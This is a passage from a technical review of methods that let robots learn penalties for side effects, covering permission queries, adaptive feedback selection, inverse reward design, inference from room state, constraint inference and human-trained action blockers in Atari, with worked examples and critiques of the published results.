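A question can also be worthwhile when the robot has a permitted plan but a slow one, and their 2018 paper shows how to choose questions in that case. Suppose the robot has three possible plans:

- The detour takes 14 steps and changes nothing.
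- The short route takes 10 steps and dirties the rug.
- A route through the study takes 8 steps, but the robot must open a door and push a stool aside.

The owner has time to answer questions about two features. The robot chooses the pair by minimax regret, which means that it considers the most it could lose by not asking about the other features and makes that loss as small as possible:

regret(Q) = max over C of [V(C) − V(C ∩ Q)]

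Q is the set of features the robot asks about, and C is a set of unknown features that the owner would allow it to change. V is the value of the best plan that changes only the features in brackets. The first term is the value the robot could achieve if it knew all the owner's wishes, and the second is the value it can achieve with the answers it has.

| Questions about | Worst case | Best plan with full knowledge | Best plan after asking | Regret |
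|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and door | Rug locked, door and stool free | 8 steps | 14 steps | 6 |
| Rug and stool | Rug locked, door and stool free | 8 steps | 14 steps | 6 |
| Door and stool | Rug free, door or stool locked | 10 steps | 14 steps | 4 |

The robot asks about the door and the stool. Permission to change only one of them would be useless, so a method that scored each question separately could easily miss this pair.

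With 20 unknown features, the owner's wishes could take more than a million forms. To reduce the work, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the plans that would be best under some set of permissions and consider only the features those plans change. If none of these plans touches the curtains, the robot never needs to ask about the curtains.

Minimax regret doesn't require an estimate of how likely the owner is to say yes. That is convenient, but the robot can waste questions on changes the owner is likely to refuse. For example, if the owner keeps the door shut because of the cat, the robot would do better to ask about moving the rug than about opening the door.

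### When no plan is permitted

Now suppose a sofa blocks the detour, so every remaining plan changes something. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to find a permitted plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

They treat this as a version of set cover, the problem of choosing as few items as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. The robot has two collections to cover:

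- The changes each plan requires are {rug} and {door, stool}. A "no" rules out every plan that requires that change. Once the owner's refusals cover both sets, no permitted plan exists.
- The smallest combinations of locked features that would block the task are {rug, door} and {rug, stool}. A "yes" removes every combination that contains that feature. Once the owner's permissions cover both, a permitted plan exists.

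The robot should ask about the rug first. A "yes" removes both blocking combinations, so the robot needs no more questions, while a "no" still rules out one of the two plans. A question about the door can remove only one combination or rule out one plan. The choice of question also depends on how likely the owner is to free each feature. If the owner refuses to let the robot dirty the rug, the robot asks about the door. A second refusal proves that it can't complete the task with permission, so it leaves the box where it is.

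A robot with a learned penalty would instead carry on and do the least harm it could, which an owner may prefer when the only thing at risk is a rug. The owner can't express that preference with a yes-or-no permission.

Asking permission also works only for features in the robot's model. The original box-pushing robot's model doesn't include dirt, so the robot can't lock the rug's condition. It could still show the owner an example of pushing the box over the rug and ask whether that was acceptable.

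### Choosing the states

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* takes this second approach with a method called adaptive feedback selection (AFS). The robot repeatedly chooses a batch of states and then a feedback format for that batch, asks the person, and retrains its model of side effects. It stops when the query budget runs out or the model matches the answers closely enough.

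Before it starts, the robot needs a model of the person's preferences about feedback. The model consists of the available formats, the probability ψ(f) that the person will answer a request in format f, and the time or mental effort C(f) that answering takes.

The robot first groups states with similar features into clusters, because states with the same features are likely to involve the same harm. In a simulated city, for example, the relevant features are the type of surface and whether there is a puddle. With three clusters, the robot can separate concrete, dry grass and grass with puddles. The researchers use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, but people could also define the clusters by hand.

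In the first round, all clusters have equal weight. After that, a cluster gets more weight if the answers from it differed more from what the model had predicted. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(l) log(p(l)/q(l))

The sum runs over three labels, *l*: no harm, mild harm and severe harm. For a given state, p(l) is the share of actions with that label in the recorded feedback, and q(l) is the share with that label in the model's predictions. If the shares are identical, the divergence is 0.

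In the researchers' earlier illustration, the model wrongly predicted that all four actions in a state were safe, so its predicted shares were 1, 0 and 0. After the person disapproved of one action, the shares in the feedback were 0.75, 0 and 0.25.

This divergence is infinite because the formula divides 0.25 by the model's 0. The paper uses the example to show that the divergence exposes a wrong prediction, but its text doesn't explain how the program gets a finite number. A common solution is to replace the zeros with a small probability. If the model's shares are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the divergence is about 0.60.

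The published formula also doesn't account for which action is harmful. Suppose the model predicts that going north is severely harmful and going east is safe, but the person reports the opposite. Both sets of shares are 0.75, 0 and 0.25, so the divergence is 0 even though the model is wrong about both actions.

To see how the weights work, suppose a living room has three clusters and the robot wants to ask about ten states. These divergences are invented:

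| Cluster | Average divergence in the last round | Weight | Weight × 10, rounded down | States to sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary rug | 0.30 | 0.35 | 3 | 3 |
| Silk carpet | 0.45 | 0.53 | 5 | 6 |

Rounding down leaves one state over, which goes to the cluster with the highest weight. Each cluster gets at least one state, so the robot keeps checking the bare floor. Within a cluster, the robot chooses states at random, and the researchers call these critical states.

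### Choosing the format

Next, the robot gives each feedback format a score and uses the format with the highest one:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here t is the current round number, n_f is the number of times the person has answered in format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. V_f is also an average KL divergence, between the feedback and the retrained model's predictions. The robot updates V_f only when the person answers in format f.

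In the same illustration, retraining changes the model's shares to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, compared with 0.75, 0 and 0.25 in the feedback, so the divergence is about 0.30. All of that comes from the third action, which the model now predicts is mildly harmful but which the record shows as safe because nobody has judged it in this state. The prediction may well be right, but the formula treats it as a mismatch. (The published algorithm actually starts by giving unjudged actions random labels, which doesn't match the illustration.)

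Suppose the robot is in round 10 and the person has answered every request so far. With the natural logarithm and invented values for the person's preferences, the scores are as follows:

| Format | ψ | C | V | n | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 | 4 | 3.00 | 0.76 | 3.76 |
| Corrections | 0.6 | 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.07 | 3.07 |
| Demonstrations | 0.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.50 |

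The robot asks for approval in all ten states. It then adds the answers to its data and retrains the random forest that predicts harm. If the new model fits the feedback badly and V for approval rises to 0.60, approval's score in round 11 drops to 2.19. Corrections now score higher, at 3.09, so the robot asks for them next.

The second term favors formats the robot has rarely used. n_f starts at 0 for every format, so from the second round onward this term is very large for a given format until the person has answered in that format at least once. n_f increases only when the person answers, so if they never respond to requests for demonstrations, the count for that format stays at 0 and a robot following the published formula could keep requesting them. Each unanswered request also uses some of the budget. A designer could prevent this by leaving out formats that the person is very unlikely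 to use.

The algorithm also subtracts C(f) from the budget once per round, even though the robot asks about a whole batch of states each time, so a budget of 400 doesn't mean 400 answers.

### A better fit earns a higher score

The paper calls V_f the information gain of a format and describes the method as choosing formats with high information gain. But V_f is in the denominator, so a format scores higher when its V_f is lower.

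An earlier account, *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), helps explain the formula. It defines information gain as the inverse of the KL divergence and states that a lower V_f means the feedback helped the robot learn. The published version keeps the formula but calls the divergence itself "information gain".

The first term therefore favours formats whose answers the retrained model can reproduce. This makes some sense because the robot asks mostly in clusters of states where its old model was wrong. If the new model fits the answers there, the robot has probably learned something.

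But a good fit doesn't prove that the robot has learned anything. If it asks about ten pushes over bare floor and the person approves them all, a model that already predicted no harm will fit perfectly. V_f will be close to 0, so approval will get a very high score even though the answers were useless. If V_f is exactly 0, the formula divides by zero.

A good fit doesn't prove that the labels are correct. A model trained on plain approval can match the feedback perfectly and still treat an ordinary rug like a silk carpet. The stopping rule has the same limitation, because it ends the questions when the model agrees with the recorded feedback, which may differ from the person's actual view.

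Moving V_f to the numerator wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot would then prefer formats whose answers its model couldn't learn. A more direct measure of learning would be how much the divergence fell when the robot retrained, D(p‖q_old) − D(p‖q_new), which would be 0 for the ten useless approvals.

### Simulated tests

An earlier version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* compared single feedback formats with pairs. Approval and ranking each worked considerably better when combined with corrections. The better order depended on the task. Demonstrations followed by corrections reduced harm with a smaller budget when the robot had to push a box past hazard zones, but starting with corrections worked better in the room with vases. The main argument for letting the robot choose formats as it learns is that a designer would struggle to know the right order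 in advance.

The published tests of AFS use three simulations:

- In the city, driving over grass is mildly harmful and driving over grass with puddles is severely harmful.
- In the vase room, breaking a vase on a carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe.
- In the box-pushing task, the robot can avoid harm in the hazard zones by wrapping the box first, which costs as much as one move.

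In all three simulations, each move has a cost of 1 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A program simulates the person and tends to choose safer actions.

The researchers compared AFS with six alternatives. Two serve as reference points, a robot that never learns about side effects and an oracle that knows every penalty. Three choose the feedback format differently. One picks the format that requires the least effort, another picks the one the person is most likely to answer, and the third uses a 2023 method from Ghosal and colleagues, which the paper calls reward inference. That method estimates how reliably a person chooses the better option in each format, then uses the estimates to judge which format would be most informative. The sixth is AFS with randomly chosen states.

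AFS reduced harm at least as well as the other learning methods, and its penalties, like the oracle's, were among the lowest. When the robot stopped early because its model matched the feedback, it did about as well as when it used up a budget of 400.

Avoiding harm made the task take longer. These are the average costs of reaching the goal with a budget of 400, with standard errors:

| Method | City | Vase room | Box-pushing |
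|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 36.1 ± 1.4 | 36.0 ± 2.9 | 39.8 ± 5.4 |
| Reward inference | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 37.4 ± 1.0 | 42.2 ± 2.4 |
| AFS | 64.8 ± 2.3 | 52.7 ± 7.9 | 48.3 ± 4.4 |
| Oracle | 51.4 ± 2.7 | 54.5 ± 6.7 | 44.6 ± 10.0 |

The researchers conclude that AFS reduces harm without substantially affecting the task, but that is hard to accept for the city and the vase room, where the cost rose by 79 percent and 46 percent respectively.

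Much of this increase comes from how the robot weighs its objectives. It adds the task cost and the learned penalty with equal weights and has no slack limit, so it will accept up to 10 extra moves to avoid one severe side effect. Even the oracle, which uses the true penalties, takes much longer than a robot that ignores harm. In the city, however, AFS needed about 13 more moves than the oracle. It may have overestimated some penalties, for example by treating dry grass as severely harmful after a plain disapproval, and taken detours that weren't worth it.

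The cost of AFS is also sensitive to details of the algorithm. The earlier version reported the same figures for the other three methods in the table, but its figures for AFS were 49.2 in the city and 63.0 in the vase room. The researchers then changed how AFS calculates divergence and which labels it starts with.

The earlier version also tested different numbers of clusters, and more clusters generally improved the results. But the city has only three valid combinations of the surface and puddle features, so a fourth cluster would have nothing new to separate.

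### Thirty people and a robot arm

In a first pilot study of AFS, 12 participants gave feedback to an agent in a simulated grid. They reported that the method asked intelligent questions, focused on important states and improved the agent's behaviour. A second pilot, with ten participants, checked the procedure for using a physical robot. As a result, the researchers simplified the survey and began showing participants examples of safe and harmful movements.

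The main study involved 30 people aged 18 to 72 and a Kinova Gen3, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to carry a plush toy and a rigid white box across a table with obstacles and deliver them to separate bins. Tape divided the table into a grid, and each cell represented a possible position of the robot's gripper.

The severity of a collision depended on both objects:

| Object the arm is carrying | Fragile obstacle, such as a glass vase | Sturdy obstacle |
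|---|---|---|
| Plush toy | Mild | No harm |
| Rigid box | Severe | Mild |

Participants used four feedback formats. For approval and ranking, they judged simulated actions on a screen. For corrections, they first saw a simulation of the robot's planned action. If they judged it unsafe, the real arm moved to that position and they pushed it in a safer direction. For demonstrations, the arm moved to a position and they guided it from there.

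Each session lasted about an hour. Participants practised each format four times, then rated how likely they would be to answer a request in that format and how much effort it took. The robot used these ratings as its model of the participants' preferences.

Every participant then trained the robot in four ways, in an order that varied between participants: with AFS, with AFS using random states, with AFS using only demonstrations, and with reward inference. After each one, they watched the robot do the task and filled in a questionnaire. The averages were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

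| Method | Penalty for side effects | Workload (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFS | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 (0.12) | 7.04 (0.32) |
| Reward inference | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 (0.19) | 6.68 (0.32) |
| AFS, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 (0.19) | 5.88 (0.30) |
| AFS, random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 (0.15) | 5.88 (0.32) |

Choosing the states and choosing the format both seem to matter. Without either one, the average penalty was more than 10, the equivalent of one severe collision. With both, it was less than 4. These differences are large compared with the standard errors.

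AFS's advantage over reward inference is much less certain. The difference is 1.17, which is smaller than the standard error of the AFS average, and the paper reports no significance test for the penalties. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for AFS runs from 1.4 to 6.3, which includes reward inference's penalty of 5.

AFS was also less consistent. The robot trained with reward inference had a penalty of exactly 5 every time, equivalent to one mild collision, since its standard error was zero. If the standard error for AFS is calculated across the 30 participants, at least one participant's robot must have had a penalty of about 15 or more. An owner might prefer the robot with one predictable mild collision.

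### Effort and trust

The researchers expected AFS to require less effort than the other methods. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, found that workload differed between the four methods (F(3, 87) = 3.73, p = 0.014). But in pairwise comparisons, the only significant difference was that AFS with random states felt easier than reward inference (p = 0.033). The full version of AFS did not feel significantly easier than any of the other methods.

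Workload also varied between formats (F(3, 87) = 3.33, p = 0.023). On a seven-point scale, approval averaged 2.11 and demonstrations 2.62, a modest but statistically significant difference (p = 0.026). No other pair of formats differed significantly. Both averages are close to the "very low" end of the scale. These ratings may reflect the one-hour session as much as the formats, and someone who had to correct a household robot every evening might rate the effort differently.

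Participants rated AFS highest for competence. Its rating was significantly higher than those of the versions with random states (p = 0.002) or only demonstrations (p < 0.001), but comparable to that of reward inference.

The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. Participants rated their confidence in the robot's safety before and after training, and the researchers report that confidence increased with AFS. They don't give the averages or a statistical test in the text. According to the chart's description, trust fell with all four methods, but the journal uses AI to help generate these descriptions, so this one could be wrong.

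Participants also rated how well the robot's questions matched their own views, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. AFS averaged 3.79 for its choice of formats and 3.14 for its choice of states, with no significant differences between methods. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants on average leaned slightly towards disagreement. The researchers nevertheless take the results as a sign that participants found the questions relevant and in line with their preferences. AFS may have chosen useful states despite these ratings, since people don't necessarily know which examples a random forest needs.

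### Known preferences and accurate answers

AFS assumes that the robot knows how likely a person is to answer in each format and how much effort an answer takes. In the arm study, people predicted these values for themselves after a few minutes of practice. The algorithm doesn't revise the estimates if a person answers less often than expected.

The method also assumes that the probability of an answer is the same in every state and at every time. This fits poorly with one of the researchers' reasons for using several formats. They describe a person who is willing to give detailed corrections when a household robot is near a fragile vase, but only wants to give quick approvals during routine movements. Representing that person would require ψ to depend on the state. The researchers acknowledge that the method could allow this, but they expect such probabilities to be difficult to estimate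 accurately.

AFS also assumes that whenever the person answers, the answer is immediate and accurate. The simulated person meets this assumption by choosing only from safe actions when any exist, but a tired owner may answer slowly or inaccurately.

Finally, the method works only if the world can be divided into separate states and actions. Tape on the table divided the arm's workspace into cells, but an arm can also stop between cells and approach an obstacle from countless angles. The researchers expect that identifying critical states and calculating divergences will be difficult in a continuous space. People may also find it easier to judge a complete movement than a single position, but AFS needs feedback on individual states.

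## Can the penalty be inferred without asking?

A robot can also learn about the missing penalty without asking people. The reward a designer wrote, the condition in which residents have kept the room, and any occasion when the robot watched someone carry a box across it all provide evidence about the penalty, if the robot has a reasonable model of how people's wishes lead to what it observes.

### The reward the designer wrote

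*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment they had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that takes it literally may drive straight in. But a reward with a large lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on her map, so the robot can't tell from her reward which of the two she meant.

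The reward for a trajectory ξ is wᵀφ(ξ), where φ counts features such as steps and lava cells, and w holds the weight of each feature. The designer wrote the weights w̃ for a training environment M̃, and φ̃ is the average feature count when the robot follows w̃ there. The robot's belief about the true weights is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, or what the robot believed about w before considering the written reward. The exponential is large when the written reward leads to behaviour that scores highly under w. Z(w) sums this exponential over every reward the designer could have written. β represents how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards.

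Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely possibilities: the owner doesn't mind about the rug, or each rug cell costs 5. The designer could have written either reward and chose the one without a rug penalty. If the robot always takes the best route for the reward it is given, the formula produces these beliefs:

| Training room | β | Probability that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|
| No rug | Any value | 50% |
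| Rug on the 10-step route | 1 | 0.25% |
| Rug on the 10-step route | 0.1 | 37% |

If the training room has no rug, the rewards with and without the penalty produce the same route, so the robot learns nothing about rugs. When there is a rug, the robot treats a missing penalty as a deliberate choice. It becomes almost certain that nobody minds the dirt, even if the designer was careless and never noticed it. A lower β limits this error but also makes the robot slower to trust correct rewards.

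Bad luck can mislead the robot in the same way, for instance if a plastic sheet covered the only rug in the training room and the robot's features don't record the sheet. The robot can also make the same mistake if it wrongly assumes that the designer had a way to write a rug penalty.

Uncertainty alone won't save the rug. If the possible weights are −5, 0 and +5 per rug cell, all equally likely, their average is 0 and a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the robot's belief and choose the trajectory whose worst case is best:

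ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over sampled w of wᵀφ(ξ)

The worst case is −20 for the short route and −14 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. This result depends on the prior, so someone still has to decide how bad an unknown surface might be. If the prior allowed nothing worse than −1 per rug cell, the short route's worst case would be −12, and the robot would take it and dirty the rug.

In the researchers' internal comparison, the planner was much more robust when it took the worst case separately at each time step. They suspect this is because a single sampled w then needs to capture the danger of only one type of terrain, instead of all types at once.

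The training maps in their main experiment were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the simple version, the robot had a feature that identified lava, while in a harder version it had only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The researchers show how often the robot entered lava only in a bar chart. They conclude that the cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the simple version, and results with the raw measurements were similar. All methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and the target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

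The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Almost every home contains something that the training room lacked, so a household robot might be nearly as restricted as one told to touch nothing else.

The method also requires a lot of prior knowledge. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot needs the written reward, the set of rewards the designer chose from, and a model of how an agent behaves under each one. The robot also needs the training environment and features that can express the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several rewards, each written for a different environment. A designer could then write one reward for a bare hallway and another for a carpeted bedroom, and the second would provide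 evidence about carpets.

### The condition of the room

By the time a robot starts work in an occupied house, the residents have already shaped the house's condition. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that an intact vase in the middle of a walkway is evidence that people have been stepping around it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives an example closer to the rug. If people can reach a place by a paved path or over a carpet, and the carpet is pristine, they have probably been avoiding the carpet on purpose.

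The robot sees only the present state, s₀. It doesn't know what the owner did during the previous T steps, so it considers every possible past:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over all trajectories τ that end in s₀

Here θ is the set of weights in the owner's reward. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), searches for the θ that makes the observed state most probable, taking into account any prior belief about θ. It assumes that the owner chooses almost at random between options of similar value but nearly always picks an option that is much better than the others.

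Suppose the owner has crossed the room once in muddy shoes, with the same choice of 10 steps over the rug or 14 around it. Under this model, an owner who doesn't mind mud takes the detour about 1.8 percent of the time, while one who assigns a penalty of 5 to each dirty cell takes it 99.75 percent of the time. A clean rug is therefore about 55 times as probable if the owner minds. If the rug is in a corner that the owner never passes, it stays clean whether or not the owner minds mud, so the robot learns nothing from it.

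Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other approaches in small grid simulations. One followed the task reward alone, one penalized every change from the starting features, and one used relative reachability.

| Simulation | Task reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the walkway | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
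| Apples in a basket, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the task reward includes this | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, but the task reward omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from the owner's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The battery simulations show RLSP's main advantage over an impact measure. Relative reachability penalizes using up a battery because it is irreversible. RLSP starts with a running train and one battery missing, infers that the owner used the battery to keep the train going, and uses a battery for the same purpose.

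In the last simulation, the owner's route never went near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that the owner cared about it, and the robot broke it. Surprisingly, the robot avoided the vase when RLSP was not given the owner's starting position and had to consider every possible one. Some of the possible routes then passed the vase, so finding it unbroken was evidence of care.

Knowing the owner's starting position also caused a smaller error in the room with the vase in the walkway. RLSP inferred that the owner slightly liked carpets, only because most routes to their destination crossed one. When the starting position was unknown, the inferred weight on carpets fell to almost zero.

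The robot also has to assume how long the owner has been acting. Almost any state is consistent with almost any preference if the assumed time is too short. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid but misjudges what the owner wants done. For example, if the owner has picked two apples and the robot assumes this took 100 steps, it will infer that the owner probably doesn't care much for apples.

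In these tests, the robot had hand-coded features, such as the number of broken vases, and a complete model of how the world works. The researchers also tuned the balance between the inferred reward and the task reward for every method using the correct behaviour, which a robot in a real house wouldn't know.

### Simulating the past in larger worlds

A real room has too many possible pasts to list, so *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples likely ones. One neural network predicts which action the person took last, and another predicts the state before that action. The robot alternates between them to simulate a few steps backward. It then simulates forward from there, using its current estimate of what the person wants, and adjusts the estimate if the two simulations have different features. If it wrongly believes that the owner wants the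 vase broken, the backward simulation has an intact vase, the forward one has a broken vase, and the update raises the reward for leaving the vase intact.

This version, Deep RLSP, learns its own features, but it still needs an accurate simulator to run forward. When the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting behaviour did not carry over to the actual environment. They also got worse results when they extended the simulated past from 10 steps to as many as 30, probably because small errors accumulated.

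Deep RLSP behaved like the original algorithm in the grid simulations, though with the hand-coded features restored. Its larger tests measured whether a simulated robot could learn a skill from a snapshot. From one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance fairly well. For running backward, it scored 5,730 from one snapshot, while a much simpler method that rewarded states resembling the snapshot scored 12,443. None of these larger tests measured side effects, so the evidence that the method prevents damage still comes from small grids.

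*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) applies a related idea to household objects. The robot infers where to put new items from the current arrangement, without asking for instructions. This is harder when the user is happy to keep an item in several places.

A room can mislead the robot when its residents did not choose the state it is in. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that ignores how little time he has might conclude that he likes the mess. If a cat broke the vase and the robot's model contains no cat, the robot may blame the owner and infer that broken vases are acceptable. A muddy rug looks the same whether its careless owner regrets the footprints or doesn't mind them. The model also assumes that one person shaped the room, although most homes have several people whose actions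 interfere with one another.

### What a demonstrator avoided

A robot that compares a demonstration with its own policy can label only the actions it would have taken itself. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead consider the whole demonstrated route and look for a constraint that would explain it. If someone passes up a quicker route, something on that route may be forbidden.

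They assume that the probability of a permitted trajectory is proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is its total reward, so each extra step makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. Banning something removes trajectories and makes the remaining ones more probable. The best ban removes the most probability without ruling out anything the person demonstrated.

Suppose a room has four routes. The owner takes the one on the left, and the robot considers banning the rug, the corner with the vase, or the passage on the right. Each column shows the predicted probabilities after one more ban:

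| Route | Steps | No bans | Rug | Rug and vase corner | Rug, vase corner and right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 10 | 85.3% | – | – | – |
| Past the vase | 12 | 11.5% | 78.7% | – | – |
| Left passage (demonstrated) | 14 | 1.6% | 10.7% | 50% | 100% |
| Right passage | 14 | 1.6% | 10.7% | 50% | – |

The first two bans are plausible, but the third is wrong, since the owner just happened to go left. To prevent such overfitting, the algorithm stops when another ban would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and its predictions by no more than a set threshold, for which Scobee and Sastry use 0.1. With a single demonstration, the third ban reduces the divergence by 0.69, so the algorithm accepts it. If the owner had gone left once and right once, the algorithm could not have banned either passage.

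The researchers found the same pattern in a 9-by-9 grid. The algorithm inferred fewer false bans when it had more demonstrations, and many when it had fewer than ten and the threshold was very low. With 100 demonstrations, it found most of the true bans but missed one on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so that move would have been rare even without the ban.

They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm first learned the volunteers' usual preferences from walks without the obstacle. It then correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but also banned three empty cells.

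A ban carries less information than a penalty because it doesn't show whether crossing a silk carpet is worse than crossing a rug. The algorithm also rejects any ban that a demonstration breaks, so if an owner absent-mindedly crosses the rug once, the robot won't learn to avoid it, however often the owner did so before. The robot may also learn a ban it doesn't need. If a dog was asleep by the vase during every demonstration and the robot didn't notice the dog, it may permanently ban that corner.

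The method also requires the robot to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. If the owner took a longer route to enjoy the view from the window, a robot that assumes the owner wanted the fewest steps will wrongly infer that something on the shorter route is banned. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by sorting demonstrators into groups and learning each group's preferences along with the bans all the groups share.

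### Would not or could not?

Scobee and Sastry use the word "constraint" for both what is prohibited and what is impossible. In their example, a speed limit keeps a car below 100 km/h, and a weak engine limits its acceleration. Either kind of constraint would explain why a car never does something, but only the speed limit reflects what anyone wants. An owner with a bad knee may carry a box the long way around to avoid a step. A robot watching could conclude that the step is off limits, although the owner would be happy for it to take the short way.

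Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that a demonstrator's abilities affect the inferred constraint even when the underlying ban is real. A driver who avoids hitting trees also avoids every position and speed from which a collision would be inevitable, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish a ban on hitting trees from a ban on those positions and speeds. They prove that an idealised version of constraint inference learns the second, broader ban.

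That set depends on how well the demonstrator can steer and brake. A robot that stops faster than the demonstrator would stay further from the trees than it needs to. A robot that stops more slowly could enter a position that the demonstrator could recover from but the robot can't.

Watching a second participant may help. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers a robot's physical limits from how it works with a partner. In a test with two fixed robot arms, including the partner's behaviour roughly halved the error. The partner's adjustments revealed limits that were hard to identify from the constrained arm alone.

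Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, reduce what the robot must know about the world. Many earlier methods needed either an exact model of how the robot moves or examples of unsafe behaviour. Theirs learns an approximate model of movement from safe demonstrations alone, then uses it in two ways:

- If the demonstrator could have improved a route slightly but didn't, the robot looks for a boundary there. For example, an owner who keeps cutting a corner right up to the edge of the rug reveals where the edge is. The mathematical form of this idea is a set of rules for constrained optimization called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions.
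- The robot imagines nearby routes that would have earned more reward and treats them as evidence of what the demonstrator was avoiding. It never has to try them.

In simulated robot-control tasks, the method recovered constraints more accurately than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets, and the resulting behaviour was safer. It requires less knowledge of physics but still assumes almost as much about the person, including that their demonstrations are close to optimal and never break the constraint. The main version also assumes a known reward.

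### When to infer first

Inference is a good starting point when people have had many chances to cause the harm, could easily have done so, and would have saved effort by doing so. A clean rug on the owner's daily route meets all three conditions, but a vase in the spare room doesn't. Neither does damage that only the robot is likely to cause. For example, an owner who never pushes gritty boxes around will have a grit-free rug whether or not they mind grit. The robot should save its questions for cases that don't meet the conditions.

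Wrongly inferring permission can also do more harm than wrongly inferring an objection. If the robot wrongly infers that the owner doesn't mind about the rug, it stains the rug, whereas the opposite mistake only adds four steps to its walk. It therefore seems sensible to act on an inferred objection for the time being, but to check an inferred permission before doing anything hard to undo.

Some researchers propose combinations of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be essential, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell the owner when the task conflicts with what it has inferred from the room. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses the robot's remaining uncertainty to choose the most informative next demonstration. A robot using adaptive feedback selection could start with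 inferred labels instead of random ones.

Asking can also reveal whether a person avoids an action by choice or because they can't do it. The robot could watch the owner with the bad knee avoid the step many times and still not know why, but the owner could easily explain.

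## Does penalty learning scale to neural networks and large robot models?

The box-pushing robot learns its penalty from six combinations of two features, and a planner uses that penalty to compare whole routes. A robot that steers by camera rarely gets the same image twice, and its arm can move by any amount in any direction. It usually learns by trial and error, so it may dirty the rug hundreds of times before it learns to go around it. The slack calculation also fails, because nobody can disable every harmful action in a continuous space and then solve the remaining problem exactly.

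Researchers have kept the separate signal for harm but replaced the random forest and the planner with neural networks.

### Blocking actions in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents that never cause a catastrophe, even while learning. They chose one catastrophe for each of three Atari games. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

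Their method has three stages:

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. If the agent chooses a catastrophic action, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward.
2. The researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to predict from the image and the chosen action whether the person would have blocked it. They set its threshold low, so that it blocks too much rather than too little.
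3. The Blocker replaces the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, at full speed, and never stops checking.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents using the method caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

The researchers also tested the penalty without the blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by causing a catastrophe, yet the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new experience. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen for long enough no longer experiences the penalty for going there, forgets it, and eventually goes there again.

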